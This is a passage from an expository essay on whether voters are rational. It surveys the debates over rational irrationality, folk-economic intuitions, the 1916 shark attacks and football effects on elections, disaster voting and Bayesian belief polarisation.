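Paulson argues that this combination is impossible. He adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire offers a large sum to anyone who can *intend* to drink an unpleasant toxin. Paulson uses the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's version, in which a scientist with a reliable intention-detector offers you $100 to intend to jump out of a third-storey window. You don't have to jump to get the money. Intending to jump does no harm, so it may seem worth doing for $100, although jumping clearly isn't.

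Paulson, following Hieronymi, argues that to intend to jump is to have settled the question of whether to jump, so only reasons for jumping can make the intention rational, and $100 is not a good enough reason. He thinks the same is true of beliefs about policy. To believe that a tariff is the best policy, all things considered, is to commit oneself to it. If the tariff would make Carl poorer, the pleasure of believing in it cannot make that commitment rational, however unlikely his vote is to affect the outcome. Another explanation, that intending to jump is unwise because it makes jumping more likely, would not apply to Carl, because his belief in the tariff hardly makes the tariff more likely.

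One might reply that Carl does not know the tariff would make him poorer. Paulson answers that Caplan's theory is supposed to explain Carl's belief by showing that it is rational. If it were, a perfectly rational Carl who knew all the facts could openly follow the same reasoning and keep the belief, and Paulson thinks he could not. Paulson allows that a sick person may have a practical reason to expect recovery against the evidence, if optimism improves her chances. But her belief is about what will happen, whereas Carl's is about what to do. Paulson concludes that voters like Carl are simply in error. The time and effort needed to find out more may explain why they stay in error, but the false belief is then an unfortunate by-product of a sensible decision not to inquire.

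Manor (2025), in *Rational irrationality*, defends Caplan's idea by distinguishing the voter from the person at the window. A person can choose to jump, but a single voter cannot enact a tariff. Believing "I should build a house" also commits a person to much more than believing "we should build more housing". Manor then considers an intelligent person in North Korea who risks prison by doubting the ruling party and cannot change its policies. On Paulson's argument, it would be irrational for her to believe what the party wants her to believe, which Manor finds hard to accept.

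The second difference is in what people already know. Everyone knows what happens to someone who jumps out of a third-storey window, but the harm from a tariff is not obvious. Carl can keep his belief by leaving a plausible idea unexamined, without suppressing a truth he has seen. Manor draws on Simon to reject the all-knowing Carl as a standard of rationality, because real people have to ration their attention. They can therefore reasonably demand less evidence for a belief about trade than for one about a car they want to buy.

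Manor's second reply answers Paulson's argument but also brings their positions closer. If Carl never looks into tariffs, his error is very like the by-product that Paulson describes. Rational irrationality then adds only the claim that comfort, as well as the effort of finding out, stops Carl from looking and influences which way he errs. Manor keeps some of this, because he thinks voters enjoy a political opinion only if they hold it with conviction.

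His defence also conflicts with Caplan's claim that basic economic truths are obvious to any normal adult who calmly considers them. Manor says that protecting domestic industries seems self-evidently good for jobs, and that it took Adam Smith and David Ricardo to show otherwise. If Caplan is right, people who stay wrong seem to be avoiding the truth, whereas if Manor is right, most of them have just never studied economics.

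### Intuitions from smaller societies

Lack of study can explain why people are wrong about the economy, but not why so many are wrong in the same direction. In *Folk-economic beliefs* (2018), the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen proposed an explanation that does not depend on voters preferring comforting beliefs. They argue that people think about modern economies with intuitions that evolved for exchange and rivalry in small groups.

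When two groups compete, one group's gain is often the other's loss, so people may take news that another country is profiting from trade as a sign that their own is losing. People are also quick to notice anyone who takes from the group without contributing, which may be why many suspect immigrants and welfare recipients of doing so. People who trade face to face can judge whether their partner is trustworthy, but they can't judge a distant company that way, so its profits look suspicious. In the terms of Gigerenzer's group, these intuitions were ecologically rational in small groups but are badly suited to a world market. Manor cites a similar argument by Ryan Murphy, who calls Caplan's biases a form of "ecological irrationality".

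Boyer and Petersen's account and Caplan's predict many of the same mistakes, but they differ about when people will stop making them. According to Caplan, people correct a false belief when holding it harms them enough. According to Boyer and Petersen, the prospect of harm might make people think harder, but they would still rely on the same misleading intuitions unless study or experience had taught them something better.

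Mistaken beliefs about the economy can be limited to particular markets. In *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (2022), Christopher Elmendorf, Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija asked Americans in cities and suburbs what would happen if their region's housing supply suddenly grew by 10%. Only about 30 to 40% expected prices and rents to fall. Yet respondents generally understood how a change in supply affects prices in other markets, and nearly all renters wanted cheaper housing.

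Caplan could say that people enjoy blaming developers, and Boyer and Petersen could say that a developer's profit triggers suspicion in a way that a good grain harvest does not. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a tenant deciding whether to sign a three-year lease while thousands of flats are going up nearby. On Caplan's account, she should forecast rents correctly because she will lose money if she doesn't. On Boyer and Petersen's, she may well still get it wrong.

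## Blaming governments for shark attacks, floods and football results

A voter who misunderstands tariffs and rents can still notice whether her own life has improved since the last election. *Retrospective voting* means voting to keep a government if things have gone well and to replace it if they have gone badly. Downs's citizen did a careful version of this by comparing the past term with what the opposition would have given her, which takes much more knowledge than judging the past term alone.

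Voting this way can also work. Suppose half of all possible mayors are competent, and life in a town improves in 60% of terms under a competent mayor and 40% under an incompetent one. If Ruth's town keeps mayors after good terms and replaces them after bad ones, the next mayor will be competent 55% of the time, rather than the 50% a coin toss would give. The gain shrinks as luck matters more to how a term goes, so voters do better if they can discount whatever the mayor could not have affected. Researchers have tested whether they do this by checking whether incumbents lose votes after events that no government controls.

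### The summer of 1916

In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, two off the beaches at Beach Haven and Spring Lake and two in a creek at Matawan, more than two kilometres inland. *Did Deadly Shark Attacks Influence The 1916 Presidential Election?* (Spalding, 2026) recounts that scientists had declared three months earlier that sharks did not attack people so far north. Residents dynamited the creek and patrolled the coast with shotguns, and resort towns lost millions of dollars. President Woodrow Wilson, who was up for re-election that November, sent the Coast Guard.

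The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in 2002, and again in their book *Democracy for Realists* (2016), that the shark attacks cost Wilson votes. They first compared 20 of New Jersey's 21 counties, predicting Wilson's vote share in each from his share in 1912. They allowed for a separate change in northern counties with many immigrants, where they thought party bosses had turned against him. Wilson did 3.2 percentage points worse in the four counties that depended on beach tourism than in otherwise similar counties. By the usual calculation, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

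Achen and Bartels then compared towns within Ocean County. Wilson's share of the vote fell by 13.3 points in four beach towns and by 0.5 points in ten towns just inland. They put the loss in beach communities at about ten points. For comparison, Hoover's vote in New Jersey fell by twelve points in 1932, during the Great Depression.

No government could have controlled the sharks, so Achen and Bartels concluded that voters punish incumbents for hardship without considering who caused it, which they called *blind retrospection*. If voters mistake luck for skill, elections become worse at choosing good leaders and removing bad ones.

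### Testing the shark effect

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, compared all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012 with county results in presidential elections. In their basic test, an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by 0.5 points in the county where it happened, which is too little to distinguish from chance. They ran ten versions of the test, for example counting only attacks in election years or treating a state's whole coast as affected. The estimated effect was positive for the president's party in four of the ten, and none was as large as one point in either direction.

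They also repeated the New Jersey county comparison with other choices a researcher might have made, such as counting only the two counties where the attacks happened or dropping the adjustment for party bosses. Of 396 combinations, 91% gave a smaller loss than Achen and Bartels had reported, and 74% were not statistically significant by the usual test.

The town comparison involved few people. Beach Haven and Spring Lake each had fewer than 300 voters, and in a town with 200 voters, Wilson's share would fall by 8 points if 16 people changed their minds. Achen and Bartels had left out the beach town of Seaside Park because they thought it had split in two, but Fowler and Hall found that its boundaries had not changed. Including it cut the estimated loss in Ocean County from 12.8 points to 5.6, and allowing for boundary changes in other towns cut it to between 2.9 and 4.2. When Fowler and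 Hall added the other three beach counties, Wilson did 0.4 points better in beach towns than in towns just inland. He also gained ground in both Matawan municipalities, where two of the four victims had died.

Finally, Fowler and Hall ran *placebo tests*, which repeat an analysis where no effect should exist. They compared coastal and inland counties in 593 cases, each a single state in a single presidential election with no recent fatal attack. The two groups differed by at least 3.2 points in 32% of cases, so Fowler and Hall put the chance of a gap this large without any shark effect at about 0.32, not 0.01. Votes in neighbouring counties often shift together, perhaps because the same industry is in trouble along the whole coast, so 20 counties do not provide 20 independent pieces of evidence. The 32% includes gaps in both directions, but gaps in which the coastal vote fell would still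 occur in roughly one case in six.

### The argument over one small town

In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), Achen and Bartels replied that Fowler and Hall's alternatives ignored New Jersey's history. One used a list of party machines from the 1960s, and another treated Hudson County, with its docks and warehouses, as a beach resort. Achen and Bartels tried their own alternatives, such as adjusting for each county's share of immigrants, and found losses of 2.8 to 3.7 points.

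Achen and Bartels also defended leaving out Seaside Park. They inferred that residents of a neighbouring settlement had voted there in 1912, before the settlement became the separate borough of Seaside Heights in 1913, so Seaside Park's results before and after that change were not comparable. The settlement's residents had officially belonged to a mainland township, but the polling place there was more than eleven miles and two train journeys away. Their children went to school in Seaside Park. When the state legislature organised the new borough's first vote, it had to order the township to draw up a list of voters. The number of votes cast in Seaside Park then fell, while the combined total for the two places kept rising smoothly.

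This is good evidence about Seaside Park, and it restores the estimate for Ocean County. It does not explain why the pattern was missing when Fowler and Hall included the other three beach counties. Achen and Bartels declined to assess that result, saying that Fowler and Hall had given too little detail about how they classified the towns.

Achen and Bartels's answer to the placebo tests is weaker. They objected that Fowler and Hall had not identified anything else that could have shifted the Jersey Shore vote in 1916. In *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water*, Gelman considers this a misunderstanding. If coastal counties often swing for unknown reasons, a swing in 1916 is weak evidence for a shark effect, whether or not anyone can name another cause. He thinks the data are consistent with either a shark effect or none.

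Achen and Bartels denied claiming that shark attacks usually affect elections. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because they caused heavy losses and because people explicitly blamed Wilson. Fowler and Hall answered that, on this view, voters do not blame incumbents in about 99% of attacks. They also argued that 1912 was the unusual election, when Wilson faced both a sitting president and a former one, and that comparing 1916 with it had created the apparent effect. Achen and Bartels replied that 1912 no longer looks unusual if populous counties get more weight.

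The narrower claim also makes the voters look less irrational. Achen and Bartels report that people blamed Wilson for failing to solve the problem. Voters can reasonably judge how a president responds to a crisis. Fowler suggested that voters may have learned from the attacks that the government would not look after them in an emergency.

Another difficulty is that Achen and Bartels criticised voters for opposite kinds of behaviour. They found that voters punished governments for drought but not for locust plagues or the Spanish flu. Yet they thought a rational electorate could have punished governments for the plagues and the flu. Fowler and Hall objected that a theory of irrationality should rule out some results. Achen and Bartels replied that theirs does, because it predicts punishment only where politicians or groups persuade people to blame the government. That makes the theory easier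 to test, provided researchers establish who blamed whom before they look at the votes.

*Beaches or Boarding?*, another study of the case, published in *American Politics Research* in February 2026, considers the attacks together with the tourism they damaged. Tourism is central to Achen and Bartels's account. If lost income caused the swing, it should have been largest in towns that depended on summer visitors, whereas fear of sharks could have affected anyone who swam.

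### Does a football win help the incumbent?

College football is a cleaner test because voters don't expect politicians to affect the score. In *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010) studied elections for president, governor and senator between 1964 and 2006. They estimated that a win by the local team in the ten days before an election increased the incumbent party's vote share in the team's home county by 1.61 percentage points. Because a win may reflect a team's long-term strength more than luck, some of their tests adjusted for betting odds.

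A surprising result like this deserves caution even if the researchers made no mistakes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that football affects elections. Suppose also that a study of this size would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report one by chance 5% of the time. By Bayesian updating, a positive result raises the reader's probability to

0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.24

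The effect is now almost five times as likely to be real as before, but it is still probably a false alarm. The probability that it is real could be even lower if journals tend to publish striking results and ignore studies that find nothing.

Fowler and Montagnes (2015) tested whether college football wins help incumbents by looking for other patterns that should appear if the effect were real. It should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county than elsewhere in the state, and where the incumbent is running again. They found none of these patterns, and they found no effect from professional football, which is more popular. They also looked at counties that voted in the same year for two offices held by different parties. A win should have helped both incumbents, but they did not find the effect there either. Healy, Malhotra and Mo replied in a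 letter that, after reconsidering all the evidence, they still believed that wins help incumbents.

Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber then joined Malhotra and Mo to repeat the study with elections up to 2016. They *preregistered* it, publishing their plan of analysis in advance so that they could not pick the most favourable test after seeing the results. The estimates were weaker, but most still pointed in the expected direction, and the team concluded that the evidence broadly supported the original finding.

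Fowler and Montagnes disputed this in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* (The Journal of Politics). Most of the combined data came from the original study, so the combined estimate would have remained positive even if the original result had been a fluke. For example, if 1,000 old cases show a gain of 1.6 points by chance and 250 new ones show a loss of 0.4, the combined estimate is still a 1.2-point gain. When they looked at the new elections alone, they found that most estimates had the opposite sign from the original result. They also concluded that the new elections ruled out an effect as large as the original one.

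In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, Graham and colleagues agreed that the original finding was overstated but maintained that new data strengthened it. The two sides disagreed partly over which elections counted as new. Graham and colleagues included those from 1980 to 1984 because the 2010 study had no betting odds for those years. Fowler and Montagnes pointed out that the 2010 study had already used the football and election results from those years, and that the published plan had described them as "in-sample". Graham and colleagues had the stronger case in arguing that researchers learn more from a few well-motivated tests than from averaging many. Even so, distinguishing a real effect from a fluke requires independent evidence, which here offers little support for the finding.

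### Where the estimates stand

The table shows how each original estimate has fared.

| Event | Original estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 attacks, beach counties | Wilson lost 3.2 points | Loss of 2.1 to 3.4 in Fowler and Hall's main alternatives, 2.8 to 3.7 in Achen and Bartels's |
| 1916 attacks, beach towns | Wilson lost about 10 points | Gain of 0.4 across four counties; Achen and Bartels still report a loss of about 10 in Ocean County |
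| Fatal shark attacks, 1872–2012 | None | Close to zero, with losses above 2.2 points ruled out |
| College football win | Incumbent gained 1.61 points | Smaller with added elections, and mostly of the opposite sign in the newest ones |

The evidence on natural disasters is mixed. Achen and Bartels found that droughts and wet spells usually hurt the president's party in the twentieth century, but the size of the effect varied greatly. Graham and colleagues also repeated that study and one of tornadoes, and each held up well in some respects and badly in others. Outside the United States, *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a study of Croatian floods, cites research on Indian elections in which governing coalitions lost 3.25 points when rainfall was one standard deviation from the ideal level. A farmer who loses a crop suffers far more than a fan whose team loses, so it would not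 be surprising if disasters affected votes and football did not.

### Why a rational voter might respond to a hurricane

Voters may be rational even if they do vote against incumbents after disasters. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg point out in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018) that a hurricane gives voters a chance to learn about their mayor. She did not cause the storm, but the damage depends on whether she maintained the drains and planned for an emergency.

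Suppose there are 300 towns like Ruth's, and a hurricane hits 150 of them at random. Voters in every town correctly believe that their mayor has a two-thirds chance of being competent and that a challenger has only a one-half chance. Competent mayors prepare for storms and incompetent ones do not, but nobody can tell whether a mayor is competent until a storm comes.

| | 150 towns without a hurricane | 150 towns with a hurricane |
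|---|---|---|
| Competent mayors | 100, all re-elected | 100, all re-elected |
| Incompetent mayors | 50, all re-elected | 50, all replaced |
| Share of mayors re-elected | 100% | 67% |
| Share of towns with a competent mayor next term | 67% | 83% |

A researcher studying these towns would find that hurricanes cut the re-election rate by a third, although no voter blamed a mayor for the weather. Voters in the towns with hurricanes had better information and chose better mayors. If they had ignored the storm, as the usual test of rationality requires, their next mayor would have been competent only 67% of the time.

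A hurricane can also help incumbents. Suppose voters think their mayor has only a one-third chance of being competent, while the challenger's chance is still a half. Without a storm they would replace every such mayor, but a storm would let the competent third show their competence and keep their jobs.

### The number that makes disasters irrelevant

The usual test does follow from a standard economic model, in which voters observe the disaster and subtract its effect. Ashworth and colleagues show how much the result depends on one assumption. In simplified notation, their model is

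g = (q − d)<sup>k</sup> + e

Here g is how well things go for voters, q is the incumbent's quality, d is the disaster's severity and e is luck that voters cannot see. The exponent k determines whether a disaster makes good and bad politicians easier or harder to tell apart. The standard model assumes k = 1.

Suppose a competent mayor has a quality of 49, an incompetent mayor has a quality of 25, and a storm has a severity of 24. The table shows the average result under each mayor, before luck is added.

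| k | Competent, no storm | Incompetent, no storm | Gap | Competent, storm | Incompetent, storm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 49 | 25 | 24 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 1½ | 343 | 125 | 218 | 125 | 1 | 124 |

Luck adds the same amount of variation to results with or without a storm, so voters learn more about the mayor when the gap between competent and incompetent mayors' results is wider. When k is 1, a storm lowers both results by 24 and leaves the gap unchanged. Voters who think the two candidates equally likely to be competent would re-elect a mayor whose result was above 37 in a normal year or above 13 after a storm, so the storm does not affect a mayor's chance of re-election.

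When k is ½, the gap doubles from 2 to 4, so voters learn more from the storm than they would from a normal year. This could happen if careful preparation matters most in an emergency. When k is 1½, the gap narrows, as it might if a storm were so destructive that well-run and badly run towns looked alike afterward.

Whether the incumbent gains or loses depends on what voters thought of her beforehand. If k is ½ in the cases that Ashworth and colleagues plot, a more severe disaster hurts an incumbent whom voters had preferred to the challenger and helps one whom they had thought less promising. If k is 1½, the effects are reversed. When voters would otherwise re-elect the incumbent, new information can only hurt her chances, so she benefits when they learn less.

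Ashworth and colleagues see no reason in principle to prefer one value of k. A fall in the incumbent's vote after a flood therefore does not show that voters are irrational unless researchers have grounds for thinking that k is 1. But if researchers may choose k and the voters' earlier beliefs after seeing the result, the model can explain a gain, a loss or no change. The value of k and the earlier beliefs are auxiliary assumptions in Simon's sense, and researchers need to measure them independently. A useful test would compare popular incumbents with unpopular ones. Blind retrospection predicts that a flood hurts both, but if voters are learning, it should hurt one and help the other.

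Voters' responses to football results are harder to defend in this way, since a game has no bearing on a senator's competence. Fowler and Montagnes suggest that football may provide the best available evidence for the claim that irrelevant events sway voters, but that evidence has held up poorly when researchers added new elections.

### Mood as evidence and as part of thinking

Neil Malhotra of Stanford GSB explains the football effect by mood in a 2010 study. A win makes fans more satisfied, and satisfied people see less reason to change the government. In a survey experiment in the same study, making people more aware of the reasons for their state of mind reduced the effect of irrelevant events on their opinions.

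This result suggests that people use their mood as a shortcut. If someone asks Ruth how the mayor is doing, she can review four years of decisions or notice that she feels content. Her mood carries some information about the mayor's performance because it depends partly on her pay, health and safety. If she doesn't know why she is content, she can give the mayor a little credit and still be following Bayesian updating. Once she remembers that her team won on Saturday, she should withdraw that credit, because the game explains her mood. A fan who knows why he is happy and still credits the mayor is making a mistake by the economists' definition. The shortcut could be resource-rational if tracing every feeling to its cause would take more effort than the answer is worth.

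Embodied theorists, who treat the body as part of cognition, would object to describing mood as evidence that the mind inspects. On their view, Ruth's contentment is part of how she judges the mayor, much as her conversation with the nurse at the school gate was part of how she chose a candidate. This could explain why people do not notice a game's influence, since they never separately decide to consult their feelings. But the experiment suggests that people correct their opinions when they learn where a feeling came from, so they seem not to want unrelated feelings to affect their judgement of the government.

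The experiment measured opinions in a survey, not votes. Many voters decide long before the last game of the campaign, and a good mood may fade before election day. Moods may well affect what people tell an interviewer even if football has no measurable effect on elections.

### Rewarding help after a disaster

Governments cannot prevent storms, but they can send relief money afterwards. Several studies find that voters' apparent punishment of incumbents for a disaster shrinks once researchers take relief into account. Researchers usually treat this as a sign that voters are rational, since they seem to be judging what the government did. Ashworth and colleagues think that conclusion is also premature. Relief gives voters more information about an incumbent, so how rational voters should respond again depends on how well they could already judge her.

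In 2009 Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet the two researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. At that rate, an official with $1 million could strengthen river banks and prevent $15 million of flood damage, or wait for the flood and hand out the money as relief. If voters reward only relief, the official has a reason to wait.

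That is a bad result for the town, but each voter may have acted sensibly. Ruth can see a relief cheque but not a flood that never happened, and finding out whether the river banks prevented one would take more work than her single vote could justify. Sean Gailmard and John Patty have built a model in which fully rational voters may reward relief and not prevention. However, the 2009 finding fits poorly with the simplest version of the hurricane example, in which a storm reveals who prepared and voters reward them. Either many voters do not learn from storms who prepared, or spending on preparation is a poor measure of how well prepared a place is.

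John Gasper and Andrew Reeves reported in 2011 that American voters punished both presidents and governors for severe weather, which looks like blind retrospection. But they also found that voters responded much more to what the politicians did. When a governor asked for federal aid and the president refused, the president lost votes and the governor gained them, whereas voters who blamed whoever was in office would have punished both.

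## Reaching opposite conclusions from the same evidence

Partisans often disagree about facts. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 80% of Americans said that Republican and Democratic voters disagree over basic facts. Of all respondents, 67% said the main reason is that these voters interpret the same information differently.

When people with opposing views move further apart after seeing the same evidence, psychologists call it *belief polarisation*. A common explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which people reason towards a conclusion they already want. This fails the economists' standard, under which only evidence may change a belief. But people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule can also move apart. Later experiments have also found much less polarisation than early ones did.

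### Two studies of the death penalty

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. They saw each study's result first, then its details and criticisms of its methods. They rated the studies, and the change in their own views, on scales from −8 to 8. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reproduces the average answers.

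| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Own change after the result that it deters | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Own change after the result that it does not | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Own change after the details of the study that found deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Own change after the details of the study that found none | 0.7 | −0.8 |

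A positive change means more support for the death penalty. After seeing only the results, both groups changed their views in the direction of the evidence. After reading the details, each group said that both studies had strengthened its original view.

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got very similar answers. They still reject the 1979 conclusion, partly because Lord and his colleagues asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. A student who has just criticised the other side's study may say that her view has hardened because she feels more strongly at that moment. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation when people reported their own change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's views before and after has found it. The psychologists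 Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that genuine polarisation is "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

The other reason is that every student in 1979 read the same mixture, so nobody could tell how either study had affected their views. Guess and Coppock randomly varied the mixture among 686 people. Some read two studies that found deterrence, some read two that found none, and others read one of each. By the corrected figures in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, switching from two studies that found no deterrence to two that did raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and by 0.23 among opponents. The opponents' shift was too small to distinguish from zero, but it was in the direction of the evidence. So people can think badly of a study without it pushing them toward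 the opposite view.

### Arguing back

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier experiments had used arguments too dull to provoke participants. They ran two studies, with 126 and 136 students, on gun control and affirmative action. They used arguments from real advocacy groups, such as the National Rifle Association, and measured views before and after with six questions instead of one.

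In one task, students could open eight of sixteen arguments, each labelled with its source. The students who knew the most about politics chose 70 to 75% of their arguments from their own side. In another task, everyone rated the same eight arguments, four on each side. Although told to be fair and set their feelings aside, students with strong views or good political knowledge rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also spent 25 to 50% longer on opposing arguments and, when asked for their thoughts, mostly wrote criticisms of them.

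These students also polarised. Among the most knowledgeable third, differences of opinion on affirmative action were almost 30% larger after the students rated the arguments than before. The least knowledgeable students mostly did not polarise. This gives reason to doubt that better-informed voters would reason more fairly.

Each of these estimates is based on about 40 students, though, and there was no comparison group that answered the questions twice without reading anything. Some people may become surer of a view just by thinking about it for an hour.

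Taber and Lodge were torn about whether the behaviour is irrational. A view that someone has thought about for years may deserve more trust than a slogan from a political opponent, so scepticism towards the slogan is reasonable. But a person who reads every new argument as support for what she already thinks cannot learn from any of them. The students in their experiment could have been doing either.

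### Reading a table about guns

An arithmetic problem with a definite answer leaves less room for reasonable scepticism. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example with made-up figures.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller percentage of cities with gun control than of cities without it. Gun control looks harmful at a glance because crime rose in 223 cities that had it and only 107 that did not.

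Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 US adults a problem of this kind, without the last column. Some saw a table about whether a skin cream cured rashes, and others saw one about whether banning concealed handguns cut crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, which reversed the correct answer. Overall, 59% of people got it wrong. Among people in the top tenth for *numeracy*, or skill with numbers, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the handgun table correctly.

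Politics made no real difference to how people read the skin cream table. With the handgun table, numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics than when it did not. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people did the harder calculation only when the easy answer was unwelcome.

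They thought this made sense for each individual, because a voter who is wrong about handguns changes nothing, while disagreeing with her friends may lose her their trust. This resembles Caplan's account of false beliefs that do the believer almost no harm, except that here the believer gains belonging rather than comfort. Everyone would be better off if people read the evidence correctly, but no individual gains by doing so alone.

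The claim about numeracy has not held up well. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so even the original estimate was compatible with a small effect. A study by Ballarini and Sloman did not find the effect, although the Cultural Cognition Project, which is associated with Kahan's research, asked in a post (2017) whether that study was a convincing test. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) did not reproduce the effect either. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found motivated reasoning, but its evidence on whether numeracy strengthens it was inconclusive.

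The largest correction came from *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a nationally representative sample and five contentious issues. Numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the result suited their politics. But people overall were still more accurate when it did, even after the study accounted for their prior beliefs. So partisans do seem to read some tables with a bias, but that bias does not seem to be stronger among numerate people.

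Part of that bias could be sensible checking. Suppose a quick look at the table suggests that gun control raises crime. Someone who expected this will stop there, while someone who expected the reverse will look again and work out the percentages. Neither needs to want a particular answer. When time is limited, it makes sense to recheck surprising results first, although participants were asked only what the table showed.

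### When two Bayesians should move apart

Suppose Ruth and Omar both think there is a 50% chance that a rent subsidy works. A think tank announces that it does. Ruth thinks the think tank would say this with probability 0.8 if the subsidy worked and 0.2 if it did not. She therefore considers the announcement four times as likely if the subsidy works, and Bayesian updating raises her estimate from 50% to 80%.

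Omar has noticed that the think tank belongs to the governing party and seldom bothers to defend policies that are going well. He thinks it would make the announcement with probability 0.4 if the subsidy worked and 0.6 if it did not, a ratio of two to three. He moves to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4

The two voters started with the same belief, heard the same announcement and applied the same rule, but their beliefs are now 40 points apart, only because they trust the source to different degrees.

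This reply to the charge of irrationality requires Omar to be consistent. If the announcement lowers his confidence, the opposite announcement would have to raise it. On his figures, hearing the think tank say that the subsidy had failed would raise his confidence to 60%. A motivated reasoner would become more doubtful after either announcement. More generally, a Bayesian's belief before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold afterward, weighted by their probability. If she expected the evidence to move her belief in one direction on average, she should already have changed it.

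The 1979 students seem to break this rule. After reading the details of either study, supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more supportive, and opponents reported becoming less supportive. This would be consistent with Bayesian updating only if some third kind of evidence, which they did not see, would have moved them in the opposite direction. However, the students reported these changes themselves, and later measurements did not confirm them.

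The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out in 2014 when divergence is consistent with Bayesian updating. In the simplest case, two people consider one claim and one piece of evidence, and they agree on how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. If they agree that the evidence is twice as likely when the claim is true, both must become more confident in the claim, whatever they thought at first. They can still disagree afterwards, but they cannot move in opposite directions.

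Rational people can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence if they disagree about a third fact that affects how to interpret it. Ruth and Omar might agree on what an honest think tank would say and what a dishonest one would say, and differ only on whether this one is honest. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence.

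Danenberg shows that voters with opinions on more than one issue can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence even without this kind of disagreement. Suppose Lena leans towards liberal policies on both the economy and immigration, and Carl leans towards conservative ones. The table gives the probabilities they assign to the four possibilities.

| Best policy on the economy / immigration | Lena | Carl |
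|---|---|---|
| Liberal / liberal | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Liberal / conservative | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conservative / liberal | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conservative / conservative | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Now both learn that whichever side is right about one issue is also right about the other, which rules out the two middle rows. Lena's probability that the liberal economic policy is best rises from 62.5% to 75%, and Carl's falls from 37.5% to 25%. The same happens on immigration. Both understood the news in the same way, and the news gave no information about which side was right.

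Danenberg also proves that this has limits. If two Bayesians agree on how to read the evidence and care about only one issue, no public evidence can polarise them in his sense. With several issues, their beliefs about combinations can't diverge as freely as their beliefs about each issue. In the example, Lena doubles her probability that conservatives are right about both issues, from 12.5% to 25%, and Carl doubles his from 37.5% to 75%. A pollster who asked only about the economy would see them moving apart, even though both had moved towards the conservative programme as a whole.

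### Why learning does not end the disagreement

Even if partisans don't polarise, one might expect years of shared news to bring their opinions closer. Political scientists have argued about this since 1999, when Alan Gerber and Donald Green pointed out that Democrats' and Republicans' opinions of a president tend to rise and fall together. Gerber and Green took this as a sign that both groups were learning from the same events without much bias.

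Larry Bartels objected in 2002 that the opinions of unbiased learners should converge, not just move in step. Suppose Democrats rate a president's performance at 70 out of 100 and Republicans at 30. Bad news then suggests a rating of 40, and both groups give it as much weight as their earlier opinion. They should move to 55 and 35, halving the gap, which should almost vanish after a few more such reports. Since the actual gap between the parties persists, Bartels concluded that party loyalty biases what people learn. He also found that many strong Democrats in 1988 believed inflation had risen under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%.

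In 2009 John Bullock replied that Bayesians who learn from the same evidence need not move closer to agreement. For example, a loyal supporter may confidently rate the president at 60, while a new voter guesses 50. A report suggesting 30 might move the supporter to 58 and the new voter to 40. Both move towards the evidence, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 18. Continued disagreement is therefore not clear proof of bias. Bullock's argument does not excuse the Democrats who were wrong about inflation, though, because anyone could have looked up the official figures.

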